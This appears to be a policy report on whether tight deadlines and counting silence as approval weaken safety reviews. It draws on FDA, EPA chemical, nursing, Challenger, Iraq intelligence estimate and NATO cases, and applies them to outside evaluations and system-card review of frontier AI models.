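The distinction also helps explain the FDA's experience. KFF Health News reports that the average approval time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, probably in part because applications spent less time waiting for a reviewer. With more staff, the agency could have cut that wait safely. If the deadlines did harm, it would have been in reviews where no idle time was left and the reviewers still had questions in the last few weeks before the deadline. The deadlines may therefore have been harmless for most drugs and risky for some, although the disputed data can't confirm this.

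### What this means for frontier models

Outside evaluators with a week or less have little idle time. They have waited for access, so they generally start work when it begins, and the slow part is often deciding what to test and building the test. The patent and radiology results are therefore probably a better guide to their situation than the referee experiment. The direction of the effect carries over more than its size, because a rise of 10 to 19 points in the patent grant rate doesn't imply an equal rise in missed flaws.

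Part of an evaluation is spent waiting for tests to run, and a deadline can't remove that wait. Suppose an evaluator has ten days and uses three to build a test, four to run it and three to study the results. If the developer cuts the window by 30%, to seven days, no time is left to study the results. More computing power can shorten the wait when many short tests can run side by side, but a single agent's two-day task can't be split up in the same way. The evaluator will probably skip building a new test and run an old one, which will produce numbers on time even if it doesn't suit the new model.

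Building time also affects how an evaluator with limited staff should divide its effort. Frakes and Wasserman point out that a patent office with a fixed budget can spend more hours on each application only by examining fewer. An evaluator has the same choice. Suppose one reviewer has 60 working days, each model contains one serious flaw, and τ is again 10.

| Plan for 60 working days | Flaws found if testing starts at once | Flaws found if each test takes 4 days to build |
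|---|---|---|
| 12 models, 5 days each | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 models, 20 days each | 2.6 | 2.4 |

If the tests are ready, the reviewer finds more flaws in total by looking briefly at many models, because the first days on each are the most productive. If every model needs a new test, preparation takes up most of a brief review, and longer reviews of fewer models find more flaws. The numbers are invented, but the reversal is a reason to consider what the evaluator had prepared before judging a five-day window. METR was well prepared in this sense for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while Apollo Research was not for Claude Opus 4.6.

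The effect of time pressure also depends on who bears the burden of proof. In most outside testing of frontier models, as in patent examination, the reviewer has to find something wrong, so an evaluator that runs out of time has fewer problems to report. Google DeepMind's safety cases put the burden on the people who want to release the model, so a governance body that is short of time should, in theory, remain unconvinced. In practice, its members may accept a weaker argument as the launch gets closer.

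The referee experiment is more relevant inside the company. A specialist with two weeks to comment on a system card chapter may well leave it until the last afternoon, and could do the work just as well with a four-day deadline. But the specialist needs a free afternoon in those four days, which is harder to find just before a launch, when the same people are often running the final tests. Companies rarely publish when staff received a draft, let alone how many hours they spent on it, so outsiders can't tell which situation is more common.

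## Does counting silence as approval make checks worse?

Counting silence as approval probably makes checks worse in some settings, but no direct test has turned up for AI or any other field, although one could exist in a specialist literature. Such a test would give comparable experts the same material and the same time, count silence as approval for half of them, require explicit approval from the other half, and compare how many serious flaws each group let through. The patent and drug studies don't test this, because both concern explicit approval.

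The existing evidence is less direct. Psychologists have studied how people respond to defaults in their own affairs, and some laws let a product or a drug trial go ahead if the regulator stays silent. Researchers have also studied why people don't speak up when they share responsibility for a check or have a doubt.

### Defaults in individual choice

People tend to keep an option that someone has pre-selected for them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in rules, covering 73,675 people. Under an opt-out rule, people count as having said yes unless they object, much like a reviewer whose silence counts as approval. On average, opt-out rules raised uptake of the pre-selected option by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no.

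The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the reverse. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, and had more influence when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A team leader's message that a draft will go out on Thursday unless somebody objects could come across as both.

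The average would be too high if researchers published striking results and left the rest unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. But they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

Research on nudges in general has held up less well. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, and a default is one kind. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations across 447 results, according to the research methods blog Data Colada. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that the average nearly disappeared once they corrected for unpublished results. Their estimate was 0.04, and a second team's was roughly zero, according to Replication Index's *What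 is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about climate nudges in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions means little, with or without the correction. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's team agreed that the differences between studies were important. Their original letter had already said that some nudges might work even where the average effect was zero, according to PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022). The dispute is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 0.68, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect, since many of the 447 results came from other kinds of nudge.

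Even a precise figure would be a weak guide to expert review. Someone who joins a pension plan or registers as an organ donor is expressing a preference and usually has no hidden error to find, whereas a reviewer has to find errors. The studies also measure how often people end up with the pre-selected option. Silent approval will increase the number of recorded approvals, but safety depends on whether it makes reviewers read less or find fewer errors.

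Organ donation shows how much official records can differ from what happens in practice. In opt-out countries, well over 90% of people may count as donors, compared with a small minority in some opt-in countries. But when Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019) compared 35 countries, they found no statistically significant difference between the two systems in the rate of donations from people who had died. Hospitals still have to identify donors and usually consult the family, so silence alone doesn't determine whether a person becomes a donor.

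Experts respond to defaults. Patel and colleagues (2016) studied an American health system that changed its prescribing software so that doctors ordered the generic version of a drug unless they ticked a box. The generic share rose from about 75% to 98%. Accepting the default was nearly always right, since generic and brand-name versions are meant to be equivalent. The study therefore doesn't show whether doctors would follow a default that was wrong.

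### Chemicals that could be sold after 90 days

In safety regulation, the longest use of silence as approval was for industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, an American company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactured a new chemical. If EPA took no action within those 90 days, the company could go ahead.

When EPA stayed silent on a new chemical, its staff had usually screened the notice and stopped work because it didn't seem to need more. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal finding about risk for only around 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80% from further review, which let those chemicals onto the market. This differs from the silence of a specialist who is ill all week and never opens the report.

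The staff had little safety data to review, however. The law did not require companies to test a new chemical before notifying EPA, and most didn't. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005), only about 15% of notices included any health or safety data. EPA mostly predicted toxicity with models that compared the chemical with similar molecules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that these reviews gave only "limited assurance" of finding the risks before a chemical went on sale. EPA thought its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, but had only limited studies to support this.

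The old law also resolved doubt in the company's favour. EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) explains that the agency would have dropped a chemical from review if the only problem was a lack of information about it.

The Lautenberg Act reversed the default on 22 June 2016 by requiring EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before a company can sell it. If the agency misses the 90-day deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but it must still make a decision and the company must still wait for it. EPA can now impose restrictions solely because information is missing.

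| | Before June 2016 | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA does nothing for 90 days | The company may start manufacturing | The company waits and gets its fee back |
| Notices that receive a formal risk finding | About 20% | All, by law |
| Outcomes | Of 40,151 notices since 1979, about 13% led to an order, a rule on new uses, or withdrawal in the face of EPA action | Of 2,267 completed by April 2025, 34% cleared without restrictions, 44% cleared with restrictions, 1% blocked, 21% withdrawn |
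| Reviews finished within 90 days | No comparable figure | Typically under 10% (2017–2022) |
| Standard notices per year | 628 (2013–2015) | 179 (2019–2024) |

The share of chemicals facing some restriction has clearly gone up, but the 13% figure makes the rise look bigger than it was. It is a 37-year average, calculated from the actions listed in EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. For fiscal years 2013 to 2015, the same table lists 652 actions against 1,883 notices, or about 35%. Some of those actions concerned older notices, but EPA may well have already been intervening more often before Congress changed the law. The withdrawal figures aren't comparable either, because the later one includes companies that withdrew for any reason.

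### The notices caught in the middle

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from the 334 notices pending when the law took effect. EPA restarted the review period for 135 of them and judged them by the new standard. Within three months, companies had withdrawn 8 and EPA had found 13 invalid or incomplete. Of the other 114, EPA cleared 22 without restrictions, provisionally flagged 84 for an order, and put 8 through a longer review.

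EPA would probably have dropped most of the 114 under the old law, so a provisional restriction rate of 74% is a large change. But the new default was only one of several causes. EPA now had to consider reasonably foreseeable uses, whereas it had typically looked only at uses it knew about or the company intended. It also had to consider people who were unusually exposed or vulnerable.

EPA's own breakdown gives a rough idea of how much these changes mattered. EPA had already flagged 115 chemicals under the old law, and the 84 bring the total to 199. For 43 of the 199, EPA was worried only about foreseeable uses, and for another 12 its only ground was missing information. If all 55 were among the 84 newly flagged chemicals, about two-thirds of the new restrictions rested on a broader standard for what counts as a risk. A law that adopted the same standard but still treated silence as approval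 could have produced many of those restrictions.

Later results also suggest that how EPA interprets its standard affects the outcome at least as much as the rule about silence. The agency cleared 66% of completed notices without restrictions in fiscal year 2019 and 14% in 2023, although the law and the default were the same. In roughly the first half of 2026, it found 13 chemicals and microorganisms unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk and flagged all the others it finished reviewing, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

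None of these figures measures harm. More restrictions could mean that EPA now catches dangerous chemicals it used to miss, or that it restricts many harmless ones. In March 2026 an industry witness told a Senate committee that EPA restricts even biodegradable substances that are safe enough for its own list of safer ingredients, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). To find out whether the added restrictions prevent harm, someone would have to compare injuries from similar chemicals cleared under each law. Requiring EPA to make a finding also doesn't give it better evidence. EPA acknowledged in 2016 that few notices came with robust test data, and it still had to rely on comparisons with similar chemicals and expert judgement.

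### The cost of waiting for a yes

Delays are easier to document. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022, EPA typically completed fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. National Law Review reported that between 53% and 90% of them took more than 180 days. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, counted about 450 pending standard notices in May 2026, roughly 92% of them past the 90-day mark. The council lobbies for chemical manufacturers, but EPA's own figures from a year earlier are similar.

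Those figures also show that EPA isn't the only cause. In April 2025, 136 of 427 pending notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. The old deadline was also less strict than it looked. About 60% of the notices pending in June 2016 were on hold because the company had agreed to pause the deadline, usually while it negotiated restrictions or EPA took a closer look. EPA often got more time when it was worried, so most of the chemicals approved by silence were ones it had already decided not to pursue.

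EPA blamed the delays mainly on a staff shortage. It had about five times as many findings to make, and GAO criticised it for lacking a long-term plan to recruit and keep the staff it needed. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told the Senate committee that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year. The industry witness instead blamed vague wording in the law. Both explanations could be true, since a broad standard creates more work for the remaining staff.

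Delay can also reduce safety. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers for *New Chemicals Program* (2025). Sixteen had experienced delays, and six said the delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. If a new chemical is safer than the one it would replace, delay keeps the less safe one on the market. The sample was small, and GAO did not check the companies' claims.

The number of standard notices also fell by about 70%. Some companies may have given up on new chemicals because of the delays. But EPA also raised its fee for a standard notice from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, and the steepest fall came in the following year. The companies that still apply may be submitting different kinds of chemicals, which would make the periods before and after 2016 even harder to compare.

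The American experience shows what happens when explicit approval is required but there are too few reviewers. Congress could have paid for enough of them but largely did not. A draft House bill from January 2026 would keep the explicit approval requirement and make EPA's head explain each missed deadline in writing, according to Hill Heat (2026).

### Drug trials that start unless somebody objects

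In the United States, the FDA must explicitly approve a new drug before a company can sell it, but its silence is enough for testing on people to begin. A company can start 30 days after the FDA receives its application, or sooner if the agency gives permission, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold".

Counting silence as approval does not seem to stop the FDA from finding problems. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) examined about 1,400 applications from fiscal year 2013 and found that the FDA had put roughly 9% on hold. This is evidence that reviewers do read the applications and object to some within the 30 days. But Lapteva and Pariser did not look for serious flaws in the applications that went ahead, so their study doesn't show what reviewers missed.

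The FDA's silence is more informative than a colleague's for several reasons. Reviewing these applications is the staff's job, and the agency can stop a trial later if new problems appear. An independent ethics board must also explicitly approve the trial before anyone takes the drug. A specialist who receives a chapter of a system card on top of their own work may have no such duty, and the release can't easily be undone if they read the chapter a week after it.

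The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, uses silence in a narrower way. When a company wants to run a trial in several countries, one of them leads the scientific assessment and writes a report. Each country then has five days to announce its decision. If a country misses that deadline, the report's conclusion counts as its decision. EU lawmakers carried this "tacit authorisation" over from an earlier directive so that countries would respect the time limits.

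At least one regulator has therefore examined the science and put its conclusion in writing before another regulator's silence counts as approval. But if the lead country overlooks a danger, silence from five other countries counts as five more approvals without adding any scrutiny. The regulation is stricter with the company, whose application lapses if it doesn't answer a regulator's question in time.

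The best-known disasters in early-stage European drug trials happened after regulators had explicitly approved the trials, so they don't help to decide whether silence is dangerous. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after taking an antibody called TGN1412. In Rennes in 2016, one volunteer died and others were seriously injured in a trial of a drug called BIA 10-2474. The British and French regulators had reviewed these trials but failed to recognise the danger. Two cases also can't establish how often explicit or silent approval fails.

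### Several people sharing one check

Adding people to a check may lead each of them to do less. In the classic experiment, by Darley and Latané (1968), students talked over an intercom with recorded voices they took for other students, and heard one apparently have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only witness, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other witness and 31% of those who thought there were four others.

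If all the witnesses had been real and had acted independently at these rates, the chance that at least one would report the seizure would have been 85% with one witness, 86% with two and 84% with five. Four extra witnesses would not have made a report more likely. This resembles the earlier hypothetical example, in which three reviewers who relied on each other were no better than one.

A meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues (2011) confirmed that people help less, on average, when others are present, but found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. A flaw in a report is also less obvious than an overheard seizure. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) came closer to the reviewer's situation by asking 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half believed a robot had already checked the boards. That half found an average of 3.3 of the five defects the robot had missed,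 compared with 4.2 for people who worked alone. Both groups spent about the same time looking, so a record of hours worked would not have shown the difference.

Hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines and sign for them, a form of explicit approval. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and did not find enough evidence that two checks lead to fewer errors than one.

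Westbrook and colleagues (2021) found one likely reason when they watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses to children in an Australian hospital. The nurses nearly always did a second check when the rules required one, but only about 1% of these checks were independent. In the rest, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. Errors were no less common when nurses did the required check than when they skipped it. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked without being required to, possibly because those nurses were more careful anyway.

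A second check can work if both people do it properly. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency and randomly assigned nurses to check alone or in pairs. All the pairs noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% of single nurses. But although the pairs knew they were in a simulation, only 33% of them noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of single nurses.

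This research suggests that, for a system card, how a company divides the review work may matter more than how many people sign the approval form. A specialist who must recalculate the main results before seeing anyone else's comments cannot rely on other reviewers. Requiring explicit approval would not by itself make the checks independent, just as the second nurse's signature did not.

### Why people with doubts say nothing

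A reviewer can also read the report, find a problem and keep quiet. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that silence in organisations is often collective. In their theory, which the article did not test, managers who dislike criticism or believe they know best create conditions that lead staff to share the view that speaking up is pointless or dangerous.

Later research supports parts of it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common fear was that others would see them as negative. Hussain and colleagues (2019) found that employees were less likely to report a problem when they thought their colleagues also knew about it, which extends the bystander effect to the workplace. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found that silence was more closely related to fear, while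 speaking up was more closely related to a belief that it would make a difference. A company may therefore have to both make objections safe and visibly act on some of them.

These studies rely heavily on self-reports, and people may prefer to remember their silence as fear when it was partly indifference. The studies also don't compare approval rules. But they give a reason to expect the default to matter even among reviewers who have read the report. The earlier calculation ruled out that effect by assuming that anyone who finds a flaw objects.

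Suppose half the reviewers who find the flaw say nothing. Under silent approval, this has the same effect as managers overruling half of all objections. Under explicit approval, the result depends on whether these reviewers sign. If they all refuse, the report stalls, and the gap between the two rules in the earlier 20-day example grows from 40 percentage points to 66. If they sign to avoid trouble, the gap stays at 40. Explicit approval lets them hold up a report without making an accusation. It is unknown whether real reviewers would do this, and an impatient manager would soon ask why they hadn't signed.

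### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission (1986), which investigated the disaster for President Reagan, traced it to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The night before the launch, the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had given NASA explicit, signed approval to go ahead.

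Thiokol's engineers had at first persuaded the company to recommend against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight, because they feared that the seals would respond too slowly in the cold. The forecast was far colder. On a conference call, NASA managers sharply criticised the recommendation and the evidence for it. Thiokol asked for a break, during which one senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted, without the engineers, to reverse the recommendation.

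Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the commission investigating the Challenger disaster that he and his colleagues had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. In a normal review, he said, the people who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe. NASA's formal rule still required Thiokol's approval, but the default had become to launch unless someone could prove that it was unsafe.

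Silence also played a part. The sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that after Thiokol announced its new position, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Several of the engineers were still opposed. The most senior officials responsible for the launch received the approval without hearing about the dispute.

Vaughan's account is more sympathetic to the managers than most. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts, and some of their evidence conflicted. For example, one of the flights with a damaged seal had taken place in warm weather. NASA's managers were used to demanding solid data, and by that standard the argument against launching looked weak.

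The engineers already had the data for a stronger argument, but they had concentrated on flights with damaged seals. The commission also included flights without damage, and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three out of 20 at 66°F or above. With another day, someone might have made that comparison. The short deadline made the evidence against launching look weaker than it was, and because the engineers had to prove the danger, this apparent weakness favoured launching.

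## How do intelligence agencies and governments clear a joint text against a deadline?

US intelligence agencies clear their most important joint reports by explicit approval, and an agency that disagrees can put its dissent in the text. In 2002 they used this procedure to assess Iraq's weapons in about three weeks, and almost all of their main judgments were wrong. Two official inquiries put most of the blame on shared assumptions and weak sources, and little on haste. Diplomats often adopt joint texts by silence instead, which works well for establishing that governments consent but is a poor check on whether the text is correct.

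### Making a National Intelligence Estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a national security question. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010) describes estimates as considered judgments about the likely course of events, sometimes with more than one possible outcome. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts, manages the work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, senior officials, military leaders and congressional committee chairs can request an estimate, and the National Intelligence Council can also start one itself.

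One of the council's officers first writes the terms of reference, which define the questions, assign the drafting and set the publication schedule, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The deadline is therefore usually set before drafting begins. Analysts then write the draft, specialists at each agency comment on it, and agency representatives meet to agree on the wording.

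Kent (1976), who chaired the board in charge of the estimates from 1952 to 1967, describes these meetings in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate*. The chair would ask for general comments, which were rarely useful, and then take the group through the text paragraph by paragraph. The best representatives brought sheets showing the wording they disliked and what they wanted instead, while the worst complained that a paragraph made them uncomfortable but couldn't explain why.

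In Kent's time the estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, and the other agencies could not outvote him. He could not make them agree with him, and a representative who failed to persuade the others could write a dissent in a footnote. Kent thought this kept the text clear, because agencies that had to agree on every sentence would have compromised until only platitudes were left.

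He was less impressed by the motives behind some dissents. When the US Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, it would dissent from any suggestion that the Soviets had little interest in building one. Even so, he believed that coordination improved far more estimates than it damaged. He based this judgment on his memory of running the process for years, not on a count of errors.

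Outside experts normally read the coordinated draft. The agency heads then approve the final text, usually on the day they receive it. They approve the text as a whole explicitly, but approval of any single sentence is closer to silent, because an agency that doesn't dissent counts as agreeing.

### Three weeks in September 2002

On 9 September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise a war, Senator Richard Durbin asked for an estimate of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Three other senators soon made similar requests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the estimate was drafted and approved. Work had begun by 12 September, and to save time the officers in charge took much of the text from earlier papers. They sent the agencies a draft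 on 23 September, held an all-day meeting on 25 September, and circulated a revised draft on 26 September. The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on 1 October, and it went to print the same day.

| Stage | Usual practice | Iraq estimate, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process | Three to six months | About three weeks |
| Review and coordination of the draft | At least a month | Eight days |
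| Coordination meetings | Often several | One |
| Review by outside experts | Yes | None |

The schedule was within the council's 1994 guidelines, which allowed for a "fast track" of two to three weeks, although the council's vice chairman considered even 60 days very fast. The agencies had drafted and cleared an estimate within hours during the Suez crisis of 1956, but it addressed a single question about Soviet intentions, while the Iraq estimate covered several weapons programmes and more than ten years of evidence.

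The agencies might have had seven more weeks. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the 2005 report of an inquiry appointed by President Bush, the chairman of the Senate committee had asked on 22 July for an estimate on covert action that would also cover Iraq's weapons. The CIA's congressional office did not pass the request to the officers who dealt with weapons, one of whom later said he could have started then. It is also unclear how the deadline was set. The council's vice chairman recalled that the CIA and the Senate committee had agreed on a deadline of 1 October, but neither had any record of this.

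### What coordination caught

The agencies disagreed most sharply about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA and most other agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and concluded that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not think the evidence made a compelling case for such a programme. The Air Force dissented about the purpose of Iraq's small drones. The other agencies thought the drones were probably meant to deliver biological weapons, while the Air Force thought this was possible but other missions were more likely.

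Later investigations supported both dissents. After the war, American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991, and concluded that the tubes were best explained as parts for artillery rockets. The Senate committee judged that the Air Force's footnote matched the intelligence on the drones better than the main text did. Coordination had therefore preserved two valuable warnings for any reader who looked for them.

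It handled other disagreements less well. The Department of Energy, which had the most expertise on centrifuges, did not believe that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but it thought other Iraqi purchases showed that the programme was under way. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The two agencies supported the same judgment for incompatible reasons, and the phrase "most agencies believe" hid the incompatibility. A joint committee of nuclear experts might have explained the dispute more clearly, but attempts to convene it in the weeks before the coordination session failed.

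Some disagreements were missing from the text or appeared in the wrong section. An analyst at the State Department disagreed with the main judgment on drones but did not join the Air Force's footnote. He attributed this to "the speed of the process". His department also doubted reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The Senate committee found that this dissent was put in the section on aluminium tubes by accident, partly because of the rush.

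In a third case, two analysts at an Army intelligence centre later complained that the officer in charge had deliberately left out their lower estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile. The WMD Commission rejected the complaint because the centre had not raised a dissent at the meeting on 25 September, in comments on several drafts, or at a meeting of military agencies on 30 September, though it could have done so each time. The finding was reasonable on the question of fairness, but the case also shows that the procedure treated the lack of a dissenting footnote as agreement, even though the two analysts disagreed.

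### What it missed

Coordinating the text did not reveal how weak the evidence on biological weapons was. The agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had such weapons, largely on the word of an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile laboratories for producing them.

Curveball had supplied about 100 reports through a foreign intelligence service, which would not let American officers question him. The Pentagon's human intelligence service passed his reports on to analysts but saw itself as a mere "conduit" and did nothing to check whether he was reliable. Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to back him up. One was already known to be a fabricator. The Pentagon service had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, and analysts began using it again that July.

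There were reasons to doubt Curveball too. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path his mobile laboratories supposedly took. In April 2002 one foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it tended to believe much of what he reported. CIA analysts knew of these problems but explained them away. They suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive satellites.

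The CIA did not share its operational reports about Curveball with analysts at other agencies. The people who coordinated the estimate did not know how much the judgment depended on one man, and the text described him as "credible", which apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically plausible. Kent could not remember a dispute in his day in which one side lacked relevant information that the other had. In 2002 many of the reviewers lacked such information, so they had little chance of noticing the flaw, which resembled the 20% of flaws in the earlier calculation that no extra time would reveal.

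### Haste or shared assumptions?

Neither inquiry thought the deadline was the main problem. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that more time might have fixed some "minor inaccuracies" but none of the fundamental flaws. It blamed "group think" among analysts, who assumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, read ambiguous evidence as confirmation and dismissed contrary evidence. The committee approved its findings unanimously, according to *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2004). The WMD Commission also found that time pressure had not substantially affected the judgments. It put more weight on the failure to check sources, and on analysts who had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

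Part of the evidence for this is what the analysts told the inquiries. Many felt that the rush had hurt the document, but most thought their main judgments would have been the same with more time. Their view on this second point is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who firmly believe something can't easily tell what would have changed their minds. The Senate committee also had a stake in how the deadline was judged, since its own members had asked for the estimate.

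The agencies' conduct when they had more time is better evidence. The CIA had relied on Curveball in an assessment of October 2001, a year before the three-week deadline. More than five months also passed between the estimate and the invasion. Around the time of the estimate's publication, an official from the foreign service handling Curveball warned a CIA division chief over lunch that the source might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agency had other sources. In December a CIA officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball, but an analyst who trusted him appears to have won the argument. The CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

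Documents about a supposed uranium deal between Iraq and Niger have a similar history. The agencies could have examined them from early October 2002, but did not do so properly until the following year, around the time international inspectors reviewed them and immediately recognised them as forgeries. One document gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday.

The extra months brought new doubts, but people who were already convinced dismissed them. A longer review before publication would probably have had the same result unless it had also included people who did not share the assumption. The council's vice chairman defended the decision to skip outside review by predicting that the experts would have been an "amen chorus". He may have been right about the experts he had in mind, but the Senate committee found that the agencies had also not used devil's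 advocates or "red teams", whose task is to argue against the prevailing view.

Haste probably made the estimate sound more certain than it should have. The summary stated that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee that there had been enough time to comment, but that the statement should have begun with "we assess that". A nuclear analyst thought the fast pace was partly why a caveat about uranium from Africa was missing. The WMD Commission traced some of the missing caveats to a late attempt to match the summary to an unclassified paper that the council was writing at the same time.

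The Senate committee described these errors as minor, but in the same report it named the failure to explain uncertainty to policymakers as one of the estimate's key failures. A State Department analyst had also told the committee that many people read only the summary. The false belief predated the deadline, but the deadline probably made it harder for readers to see how little evidence there was. The same could happen with a long system card if its authors write the summary last.

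### Rules for better analysis

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which Congress passed in December 2004, created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The director must appoint someone to check that finished reports are timely, objective, free of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in their methods. That person must regularly examine reports in detail and give Congress an annual account. The director must also make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out "red-team analysis" where appropriate.

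Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, turned these aims into standards. Among other things, analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain they are and why, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and say whether a judgment has changed since the last report. The bare statement that Iraq "has" biological weapons would fail several of these standards.

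The standards would have helped less with Curveball himself, because a drafter who believed he was credible would have written that he was. A new rule at the National Intelligence Council addresses this problem more directly. It makes the agency that collected the information responsible for reviewing and verifying the sources used in an estimate, a job the Pentagon service thought belonged to someone else.

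### Do the rules work?

*Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019) tested whether people agree when they apply the standards of Directive 203. Fifteen trained raters used a scoring guide based on the directive to assess 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. A report's score depended heavily on which rater had read it. Averages over several raters were much more consistent, and the paper recommended using at least three.

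A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With an *r* of 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of five has 0.77. But averaging can't remove a mistaken assumption that all the raters share, like the one most of the agencies made in 2002. The experiment measured agreement about the quality of a report's reasoning and did not test whether higher-scoring reports were more often right.

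Other researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed at the CIA to counter the habit of looking only for confirming evidence. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Analysts using this method in 2002 would have had to list the possibility that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left.

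Tests of the method have been disappointing. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience as intelligence analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 analysts a problem with a known answer. Those who had been trained in the method and used it were slightly less accurate than those who had not. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. These were short exercises, however, and the method could still help analysts find a missing hypothesis even if it doesn't improve their probability estimates.

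We found no experiment that gave comparable intelligence analysts different deadlines for the same task. The closest is an observational study by Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in which ten analysts had to use a collection of about 2,000 documents to explain why a rocket launch failed. Those who made no inaccurate statements had generally spent longer and read more. But the analysts chose their own pace, so the more careful ones may have been willing to take longer.

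### Adoption by silence

NATO (32 members) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, 57 members) decide by consensus. When a text is nearly settled, they can use a silence procedure. The chair circulates the draft with a deadline, often to the hour, and the members adopt it unless one of them objects, or "breaks silence", before then. This procedure relies purely on silent approval, unlike the AI companies' published rules.

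Silent approval saves dozens of governments from meeting or replying when they have nothing to add. It also lets a government accept a text without endorsing it in public. The OSCE's rules of procedure define consensus as the absence of any objection, so silence counts as consensus. A state that accepts a decision can still put its own interpretation on record, much like a footnote to an intelligence estimate.

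Governments tend to break silence for political reasons. In February 2003 NATO's secretary general, George Robertson, put a plan to start preparing Turkey's defence in case of war in Iraq under the silence procedure. France and Belgium objected on the morning of the deadline, and Germany supported them. They thought approving the plan then would suggest that war was inevitable while diplomacy was still going on, and they did not claim that the plan contained a mistake. Six days later the other allies approved the planning in a committee that did not include France.

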